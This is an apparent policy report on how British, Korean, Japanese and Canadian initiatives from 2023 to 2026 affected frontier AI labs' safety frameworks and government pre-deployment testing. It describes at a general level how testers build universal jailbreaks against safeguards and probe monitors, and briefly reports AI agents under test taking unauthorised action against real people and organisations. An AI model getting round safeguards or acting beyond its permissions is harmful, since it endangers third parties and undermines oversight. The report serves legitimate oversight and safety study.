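# Did British, Korean, Japanese and Canadian initiatives change what frontier AI companies do? The record from 2023 to 2026

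## The four governments, the companies, and what counts as a kept promise

Between 2023 and 2026 the governments of Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada tried to change how frontier labs test, document and release their AI models. Frontier labs are companies that develop models at or near the highest level of capability; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The governments convened summits, wrote codes of conduct, set up testing institutes and, in Korea's case, passed a law. All four countries are middle powers, which here means that each has diplomatic and economic weight but has few or none of the leading labs' headquarters.

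The labs have since made these governments many promises and published many documents. Whether they kept those promises is a separate question, as is whether they would have acted the same way if the governments had not asked.

### Why the four governments had to ask

Each of those five labs is an American company or belongs to one. Google DeepMind began in London and still has its main offices there, but Google LLC of Mountain View, California, is the company that agreed to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, which covers access to its models.

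Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, credits American companies with 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies with 30, according to The Next Web (2026). A looser summary of the same index, Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, gives South Korea five and Britain and Canada one each. A notable model is not necessarily near the frontier. Computing power is also unevenly distributed. Researchers estimated in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. They thought no middle power was likely to reach the frontier alone.

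The American government can order companies to do things that the other four governments can only request. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until Washington lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. A foreign government can bar a model from its own market but cannot switch it off in California.

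The middle powers' own agreements reflect this ranking. Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) on 21 May 2024, with 16 companies signing at first and 20 in the end. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertake to give "trusted actors", including their "home governments", details that are too sensitive to publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so OpenAI's is the US government. Britain or Korea might qualify as another trusted actor, but the wording does not entitle them to that status. Six months earlier, at the Bletchley Park summit, governments had accepted a growing role in the outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries", though the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing*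 (2023), left intact the responsibilities of governments where companies deploy the models.

Governments asked companies to act partly by choice. A state can regulate what companies sell inside its borders even if their head offices are elsewhere, and Korea has done so. Britain has not. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in the summer of 2026 but declined to rule out legislation. Canada had a bill, but it did not become law.

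### Safety frameworks and outside testing

Much of what the governments wanted concerned two practices. The first is the safety framework, a published document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level of capability or risk requires added protection or a halt (the threshold), and what it does when that level is reached. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. Protections against misuse are called safeguards, and they include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts.

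OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a fairly clear example. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with basic relevant technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For these models, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

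Each company writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The Seoul commitments did not change this. They call for outside input into thresholds but don't set any.

Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its release, is meant to provide a second opinion. The British prime minister explained the need for one at Bletchley Park, saying that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Britain created the AI Safety Institute to do this testing and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). The American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Canada's is the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

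The testers do roughly two jobs. First, they measure the most a model can do, which may require turning off its protections. AISI disabled the companies' own filters for this purpose in cyber tests in July 2026, eWeek reports. Second, they attack the safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who simulate attacks), described this second job in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His team tries to extract answers that a model should refuse to give, and passes what it finds to the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," he said. In that account the company is responsible for the fix, as it is for the decision to release.

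### Three kinds of instrument, and what a government can do when a company breaks one

Most of the record consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court will enforce. One example is Canada's code of September 2023, a set of measures under six principles. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023) presented the code as a "critical bridge" to an AI law then before Parliament. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* recounts, but the code remained in place.

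The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, drew up the Hiroshima code of conduct during Japan's presidency. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) is dated 30 October. The code, as set out in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers "voluntary guidance" in eleven actions, from testing before release to protecting personal data. In February 2025 the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental economic organisation, added a common questionnaire through which companies could report how they apply the code. The answers it publishes are the Hiroshima reports.

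When a company breaks such a promise, a government can complain publicly or threaten to legislate. Canada threatened to legislate in February 2026, after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without alerting the police. At a meeting, ministers told the company they would consider changing the law unless it changed its practice quickly (Osman, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy sent them a letter making new commitments (O'Leary, 2026).

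Often, though, it will be hard to show that any breach occurred. The Seoul text allows a signatory's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly, so a lab could weaken its framework, say why, and arguably still comply with the letter of what it signed.

An access agreement for testing is narrower, in that a company agrees to let a government body examine its models. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind gives AISI "priority" technical access and runs for 36 months. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* provides for closer work with AISI and an exchange of technical information. Both are "voluntary, not legally binding". In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that if a lab stops cooperating, AISI has no legal power to compel it to share a model and must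 rely on goodwill. They were writing weeks after AISI lost its early access for 17 days because of a White House request.

Access to models also does not give AISI a veto over their release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June 2026 in which one member said that AISI had found ways around the protections on two Anthropic models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The member asked whether the government would give the institute power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister did not offer that power and said that each sector's regulators were best placed to know the risks.

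Korea's AI Basic Act is the only one of these initiatives that imposes a legal duty, which binds companies whether or not they agree to it. The Ministry of Science and ICT can issue corrective orders, suspend a service that threatens safety, and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about US$21,000), according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Large foreign providers with no office in Korea must appoint a representative there to answer the ministry's inquiries.

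The maximum fine is only 0.003% of 1 trillion won, the yearly revenue that serves as one of the size thresholds for foreign providers. Fines under the European Union's AI Act run as high as 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. A frontier lab would have more reason to fear suspension. The ministry is also generally deferring both investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. So in 2026 even the binding law has depended a good deal on companies' willingness to comply.

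| Date | Initiative | Kind of instrument | What it asked of companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Canada's voluntary code | Voluntary commitment | Manage risks under six principles | Government of Canada |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct (Japan, with the G7) | Voluntary commitment | Follow eleven actions on advanced AI | European Commission |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit (Britain) | Voluntary commitment, with access for testing to follow | Support outside testing of new models | UK government |
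| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments (Britain and Korea) | Voluntary commitment | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France | AGORA |
| February 2025 | Hiroshima reporting framework (Japan, the G7 and the OECD) | Voluntary commitment | Answer a common questionnaire, at first by 15 April 2025 | OECD |
| 22 January 2026 | Korea's AI Basic Act comes into force | Legal duty | Meet transparency and safety rules; appoint a local representative | International Trade Administration |
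| February 2026 on | Canada's dealings with OpenAI | Voluntary commitment, under threat of a law | Change how it refers dangerous users to the police | O'Leary |

### Four questions for every case

1. What exactly did the company promise?
2. Did it deliver on time?
3. Did its conduct match the promise?
4. Would it have done the same anyway?

An agreement's wording comes first here because politicians tend to describe agreements more generously than the text allows. Sunak told the Bletchley summit that governments and companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release. In the chair's statement of the same day, those present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but no company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

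Delivery is the easiest thing to check. If the promised document, report or access arrived, the company achieved formal compliance. Substantive compliance means that its conduct matched the promise. Checking this takes evidence from inside the company or from its testers, and that evidence is patchy. When a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test. The last question is attribution, or how far a government initiative caused an action that would not otherwise have happened.

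A company can comply formally with a promise to publish a safety framework but fail to comply substantively because it doesn't follow the framework. Suppose a lab called Larkspur promises a government that it will publish one by 1 March, and does so on 27 February. Under the framework, if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, Larkspur must hold it back until outside testers have spent two weeks attacking its filters. In June a new model reaches that threshold. With a competitor about to launch, Larkspur releases the model after three days of testing.

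Now suppose Larkspur waits the full two weeks and so keeps its word in both senses. The government can still claim very little of the credit, because Larkspur's board had adopted the two-week rule a year before any minister asked for a framework, and the company's largest customer had written the same rule into a contract.

It is hard to tell how far the Seoul commitments explain companies' safety frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which announced the commitments, said companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Some already had, and METR dates the first to September 2023, eight months before Seoul. By the end of 2025, a European code of practice and a Californian law were calling for similar documents, so even a lab that first wrote its framework because of Seoul may now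 maintain it mostly for other reasons.

O'Leary's letter to the Canadian ministers described both sorts of change. She wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago", well before their meeting, to refine its criteria for reporting users to the police. The direct points of contact with Canadian police were new, and she wrote that OpenAI would set them up at the ministers' request.

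## Bletchley Park, 2023: published safety policies and a pledge of testing before release

Around the summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, the British government wanted AI labs to publish their safety policies and let its experts test new models before public release. The labs published their policies on time, but only some provided models for testing, and they did so later. By then, observers were arguing about whether the companies had ever promised to provide them.

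### The request for safety policies

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked AI companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's page collecting the policies also lists one from Inflection AI, a smaller American developer. It lists none from xAI or the French company Mistral AI, though both took part in the summit's session on testing a few days later.

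The companies were to cover nine areas. On the day they answered, ministers published a guide to what good policies might contain, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Many leading companies had already made promises in six of the areas in July 2023, at the White House:

- evaluating and red-teaming models
- sharing information with governments and others
- securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model
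- letting outsiders report flaws
- labelling AI-generated material
- researching the risks of AI

The government added monitoring for misuse and controls on training data. The remaining area, "responsible capability scaling", is roughly what companies now put in their safety frameworks. The guide recommended thresholds concrete enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested that companies tell the relevant government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before releasing it.

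None of this was compulsory, and the government's only firm request was that companies publish something. It had consulted companies while writing the guide, which it called a "potential menu", and thought they were best placed to judge which practices applied to them.

### How the policies scored

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of the policies with the guide in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. They did not score Inflection. The 15 researchers counted 42 practices in the guide and gave each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a practice it might have met and none for one it failed to meet. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The reviewers converted each company's total, out of a possible 84 points, into a percentage.

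| Company | Score | Main weakness the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy in place of its own |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy still unpublished |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on sharing information; no commitment to outside audits |
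| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights; monitoring of misuse |

The scores rate only what companies wrote, and nobody checked whether they followed it. Anthropic seems to have lost points because it took a question about training data to mean only its users' data, which reflects its drafting more than its practices. Meta scored low partly because it chose to release model weights openly, which leaves a company much less able to monitor how people use a model or to withdraw it later.

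The scoring also counted every practice equally, at two points each. All six companies met the guide's call to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers thought might be too vague to be useful. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly. I would therefore put less weight on the totals than on the finding that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy.

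OpenAI filled the gap in its published policies within two months by releasing its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). It had announced the team for that work before the review came out, so the British request may have affected the timing at most.

### What the summit's text on testing promised

Sunak had been seeking early access to new models for months. Time reported that, at a meeting before the summit, he got the heads of leading labs to agree to let a government task force, the forerunner of AISI, test their latest models for dangers. Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reports that Sunak announced in June 2023 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models.

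The Bletchley text came from a session on the summit's second day. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists only nine companies as agreeing, leaving out xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before, but Rappler reported that it was absent from the testing session and did not join the agreement.

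The document is a chair's statement, Britain's record of what the participants had acknowledged. The closest it comes to a promise is saying that outside tests of frontier models "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". But the passage is about governments and puts no duty on companies. The participants also did not settle when testers would get access, how much they could examine, or what would happen after a bad result.

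There was even more room for dispute over which country should test a model. Governments had accepted a role only in testing models developed in their own countries, so testing fell mostly to the United States. They also planned to share results, where it was safe to do so, with countries where a model would be deployed. A company could fairly argue that the text provided only for an American test, with the findings passed to London.

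Sunak went further in his closing speech. He welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models" and said AISI would work to be ready for the next generation of models before their deployment in 2024. The company statements in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* are more cautious. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both welcomed the new institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned access before release.

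UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the testing agreement was voluntary or binding. Axios's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described it as non-binding, though the headline presented testing before release as a commitment.

### The dispute over access in 2024

AISI at first reported good progress. Its chair, Hogarth (2024), wrote in *AI Safety Institute* on 5 February that nine companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on tests before and after release. He added that AISI had begun testing unreleased "models from leading AI companies", but did not name the models or the companies. The trade body techUK gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples in its summary, *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*.

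Outsiders had little means of checking the tests, because the AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game them, and it planned to publish only some of its results. The institute also acknowledged, in a Guardian article reposted by the London AI company Faculty, that it lacked the capacity to test every released model.

The Financial Times reported that month that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were asking how long the tests would take and what AISI would do if it found flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* quotes the government as saying that if tests found risks, it would "expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". The companies were still asking these questions three months after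 the summit, which suggests that nobody had worked out the terms of testing at Bletchley.

In the spring Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, which the Center described as the most powerful public language model at the time, without giving AISI time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta was an American company and should have to comply only with American rules. People at other labs worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to launches.

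Readers of that newsletter then disputed whether the companies had made a commitment at all. One suspected that the supposed commitment was only the text of the summit session, which contains no specific undertakings. Another thought a spoken agreement was likely, because the companies had not denied making one when reporters asked. The second reader has the stronger case, at least on whether an agreement existed, because Clark's reply would be odd if his company believed it had promised nothing. But the companies' silence does not show what the terms were, and Meta's reply is consistent with the written statement, which made testing primarily a matter for the country where a model was developed.

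AISI's own claims also became more modest. In May the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* recorded tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", in the singular, and described the companies as having agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations". Together with the Politico report, this makes it likely that AISI had tested one unreleased model by then, from Google DeepMind, and that the February accounts were overstated. The model may have been Gemini Ultra. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* names it as an unreleased model AISI had access to, but that page is an unofficial copy of a news brief and weak evidence.

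### The first confirmed tests

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model that both a company and AISI publicly confirmed had been tested before release. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported AISI's confirmation on 21 June 2024 and understood the model to be only the second that any company had submitted. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AISI shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) under an agreement between the two bodies.

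Two joint British and American tests followed before the end of the year.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Testers | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 21 June 2024 | AISI | None at launch; AISI planned to publish a portion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | AISI and the US institute | 19 November 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | AISI and the US institute | 18 December 2024 |

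The two institutes tested the upgraded Claude's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, published the findings in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The model solved 36% of AISI's "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. AISI also found that it could routinely get around the version of the safeguards it tested. Anthropic received the findings before launch. AISI did not publish its biology results.

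NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the version OpenAI supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to build workarounds. It solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, while the best comparison model solved 46%. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. A low score from a faulty early version therefore offers little reassurance about the product customers receive. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report issued with the model, mentions the government tests but omits their results.

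In both joint exercises, the testers had access for a limited time and called their findings preliminary. It is less certain how deeply AISI could examine the June model. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that AISI probably had only shallow access to a "near-final model", because Anthropic would have advertised deeper access. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on Anthropic's silence.

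On 29 August 2024 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US institute that also provided for work with Britain's AISI. OpenAI later listed this agreement in its account of how it had met its Bletchley and Seoul commitments. The listing is slight evidence that OpenAI had accepted a commitment on testing, because the same account also includes a clean-energy hackathon and a telephone number for ChatGPT.

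By November AISI had tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). Not all of these tests came before release. AISI ran its April exercise on models that were already public, and the AI Security Institute itself claimed only "several pre-deployment tests".

### Delivery and conduct

All six companies that the government had announced published their safety policies on the same day, before the summit, so they formally complied in full. Whether they complied in substance is harder to judge because they had promised so little. They described their practices, but five of the six had no finished scaling policy to describe, and the Leverhulme reviewers could not see whether daily work matched the documents.

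Whether companies kept the testing pledge depends on which version is used. The written statement did not commit any company to supply a model to AISI, so withholding one did not break it. By Sunak's version, companies kept the pledge only in part, and mostly late. Google DeepMind apparently gave access within months. Anthropic launched one major model without a British test and then submitted the next two in the table. OpenAI's first confirmed test before release came 13 months after the summit. Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had no publicly confirmed British test of an unreleased model by the end of 2024.

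When companies gave AISI access to their models, their conduct matched the looser promise to work together on testing. AISI's staff tested the models and, in the two joint exercises, gave the developers their findings before launch. But the companies decided how much time the staff had, and the version of o1 that AISI tested did not work properly.

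## What British testing changed in the models

AISI's first published tests, in 2024, were brief, and OpenAI supplied a faulty version of o1 for one of them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute much deeper access, which in OpenAI's case lasted several months. Both companies have since said that they repaired or rebuilt protections after government testers got past them, but neither has said it delayed a launch for that reason.

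### How a test works

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies because it has no power to demand access to a model. The published agreements are short and let the company decide which models AISI examines and when.

The company then gives the testers access that customers don't get. In an ordinary product, the model's refusals, the company's account bans and its classifiers (separate programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous material) all work at once, so a tester cannot easily tell which one stopped an attack. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company switched off selected protections during AISI's tests so that the testers could probe them separately.

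OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied "helpful-only" models, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. AISI can use these for comparison when it looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, defines a strong jailbreak as one that extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Without that comparison, a poor answer could mean either that a safeguard had worked or that the model lacked the knowledge.

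Both companies let the testers watch their monitoring systems. OpenAI showed AISI the chain of thought of its internal monitors, the reasoning these models write before judging a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave government testers its classifiers' scores in real time, along with design documents, known weaknesses and detailed rules on what the model must refuse. With the scores, a tester can see how close a failed attack came to succeeding and adjust it.

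Testing with protections off is itself dangerous. AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 also gave the models access to the open internet, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations while being tested.

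AISI measures a model's capabilities by giving it questions and tasks, normally running each task ten times, and by placing it in simulated computer networks to see how much of an attack it can complete. AISI's specialists attack the model's safeguards by hand and with automated tools.

AISI reports its findings to the company privately. The company assesses how serious each weakness is and makes changes, and AISI then attacks the new version. Anthropic had AISI and CAISI test several versions of its classifiers in this way before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the testing continued after release. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily during critical periods.

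Some of the resulting changes were small patches, but one was much larger. After the testers built a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's detection methods missed, the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, it was still using a more recent jailbreak to make improvements. But it credits "government red-teamers" without separating AISI from CAISI, so it is impossible to tell how much of this was British work. NIST, CAISI's parent body, credits the improvements to CAISI's research and mentions AISI as its partner.

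### Which companies have agreed to what

OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI far more access than their published memoranda with the British government set out. Under the OpenAI memorandum of July 2025, cooperation "may include" an expanded partnership with AISI, which had by then been attacking the company's safeguards for two months. Anthropic's agreement with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which AISI belongs, is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* of February 2025. Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services* reports that it provides for the two sides to continue an existing research collaboration. The memoranda seem to have recorded work already under way more than they started it.

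Google DeepMind has the longest record. Its *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the company has worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023. In December 2025 the company made two further agreements on the same day. The government memorandum promises AISI priority access, and under a research memorandum with AISI, the two will share data and ideas and publish together. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists the economic effects of AI and the monitoring of models' reasoning among the first topics. Isaac and Larter add research on models that harm people's wellbeing while following instructions correctly.

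The research memorandum gives AISI models to study and people to learn from. It also makes AISI a co-author with a company whose products it tests, which could make blunt public criticism of that company more awkward.

The terms of Microsoft's agreement, announced on 5 May 2026, are less clear. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers new agreements with both CAISI and AISI and describes testing of the company's frontier models in general terms. Its section on Britain describes research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. UK AISI's short notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, describes the agreement in much the same way. Neither announcement says that Microsoft will supply a model before its release.

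| Company | Date | Published terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 February 2025 | Continue research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | Silicon UK |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Work together on capabilities and risks; possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | UK government |
| Google DeepMind, with the government | 11 December 2025 | Priority technical access to frontier models, for 36 months | UK government |
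| Google DeepMind, with AISI | 11 December 2025 | Share models, data and ideas; publish joint research | Isaac and Larter |
| Microsoft | 5 May 2026 | Research on evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards; collaborative testing of models | Microsoft |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, also has a memorandum with the British government that includes a commitment to work with AISI (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

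There is little evidence that xAI agreed to British testing. McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, reported three days after the Microsoft announcement that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to government testing in both the United States and Britain. UK AISI announced the Microsoft partnership on its blog that week, and had announced one with ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, in February, but the blog lists none with xAI up to late October 2026. McCann may have known of an agreement that AISI never announced, or may have wrongly described an American agreement as covering both countries.

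The blog lists no partnership with Meta either. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) credits AISI with securing access agreements "with the major frontier developers", which may or may not include these two companies.

AISI does not need an agreement with a company to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment with CAISI of one such model, Kimi K3. AISI could also test any Meta model released this way, but only after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled.

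### The number of tests and the hours needed to break a model

AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, according to Hersey, and more than 30 by December 2025, according to Beaumont, its director. Beaumont does not say how many it tested before release. DSIT repeats "more than 30" for the year to March 2026, so the figure was probably slightly out of date by then. The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

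Figures for weaknesses are vaguer. Beaumont writes that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". He also mentions 62,000 found in an exercise with the security firm Gray Swan, but that exercise covered attacks on AI agents across many sectors, and the number doesn't show how many flaws developers fixed. The DSIT report's opening summary of AISI's year gives figures for models, staff and agreements, but not for repairs. The department's only key indicator for "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful material online, which AISI's testing could hardly affect.

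The Trends Report has the best evidence on whether safeguards are improving. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart and timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

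Ministers and companies could easily draw too broad a conclusion from this comparison, which covers two unnamed models in one of the most heavily defended areas. Elsewhere AISI found much less progress, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested.

AISI also checked whether more capable models are harder to attack. Using data from a public competition, it found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. It concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This supports the case for testing because it suggests that safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI credits the progress in biology safeguards to additional layers of protection at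 several companies and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. Its own testing helped companies find and fix jailbreaks faster, though the report doesn't estimate by how much.

The seven-hour figure is also becoming dated. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The GPT-5.6 result is a poor direct comparison with the seven-hour figure because the field and the model are different, but it is hard to reconcile with any claim that the problem is close to solved.

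### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The fullest public account of a British test concerns two OpenAI products. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a computer for its user. GPT-5, released that August, was the company's new flagship model.

OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework barred it from releasing ChatGPT Agent without strong safeguards, because the company had decided to treat the product as having reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. The system card describes the protections that AISI had the job of trying to break: training the model to refuse harmful requests, two levels of automated monitoring over all of the product's traffic, and bans for users who persist.

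AISI's team of specialists in attacking AI and in biosecurity started in May. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, helpful-only models and access to the monitors' reasoning. It also turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out, and OpenAI built special configurations for further tests in response to AISI's findings.

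AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. They led to changes of several sorts:

- **Products.** AISI found gaps in how OpenAI had configured its products, through which harmful material could pass without moderation. OpenAI changed the configuration.
- **Enforcement.** OpenAI fixed faults in how its systems applied its policies.
- **Classifiers.** OpenAI gave some of its classifiers further training aimed at the faults AISI had found.
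- **Monitoring.** OpenAI kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks and used it to measure and strengthen the monitors.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. AISI could still find universal attacks, but they took sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. A real attacker who set off that many would probably lose the account before finishing the attack.

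CAISI also worked on ChatGPT Agent that summer, but with a different aim: to find ways a hacker could take over the agent while someone was using it. One announcement covered both exercises.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safeguards against biological misuse in both products | Security of ChatGPT Agent against hackers |
| Timing | May to August 2025, before and after the first launch | Early access, then attacks on the released product |
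| Findings | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | Two security weaknesses, which together with a further attack worked about half the time |
| Response | Changes to products, enforcement, classifiers and monitoring | Fixes within one business day |

The weaknesses CAISI found could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and pose as the user on other websites. They are the most dramatic part of the announcement, but Britain can't claim credit for them.

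OpenAI had many other testers, so it might have found some of the same problems without AISI. The company reports more than 5,000 hours of work across three campaigns against its biological safeguards. VentureBeat describes one group, separate from AISI, of 16 researchers with relevant doctorates who made 110 attempts on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. However, VentureBeat calls AISI's access to the product's internal reasoning unprecedented.

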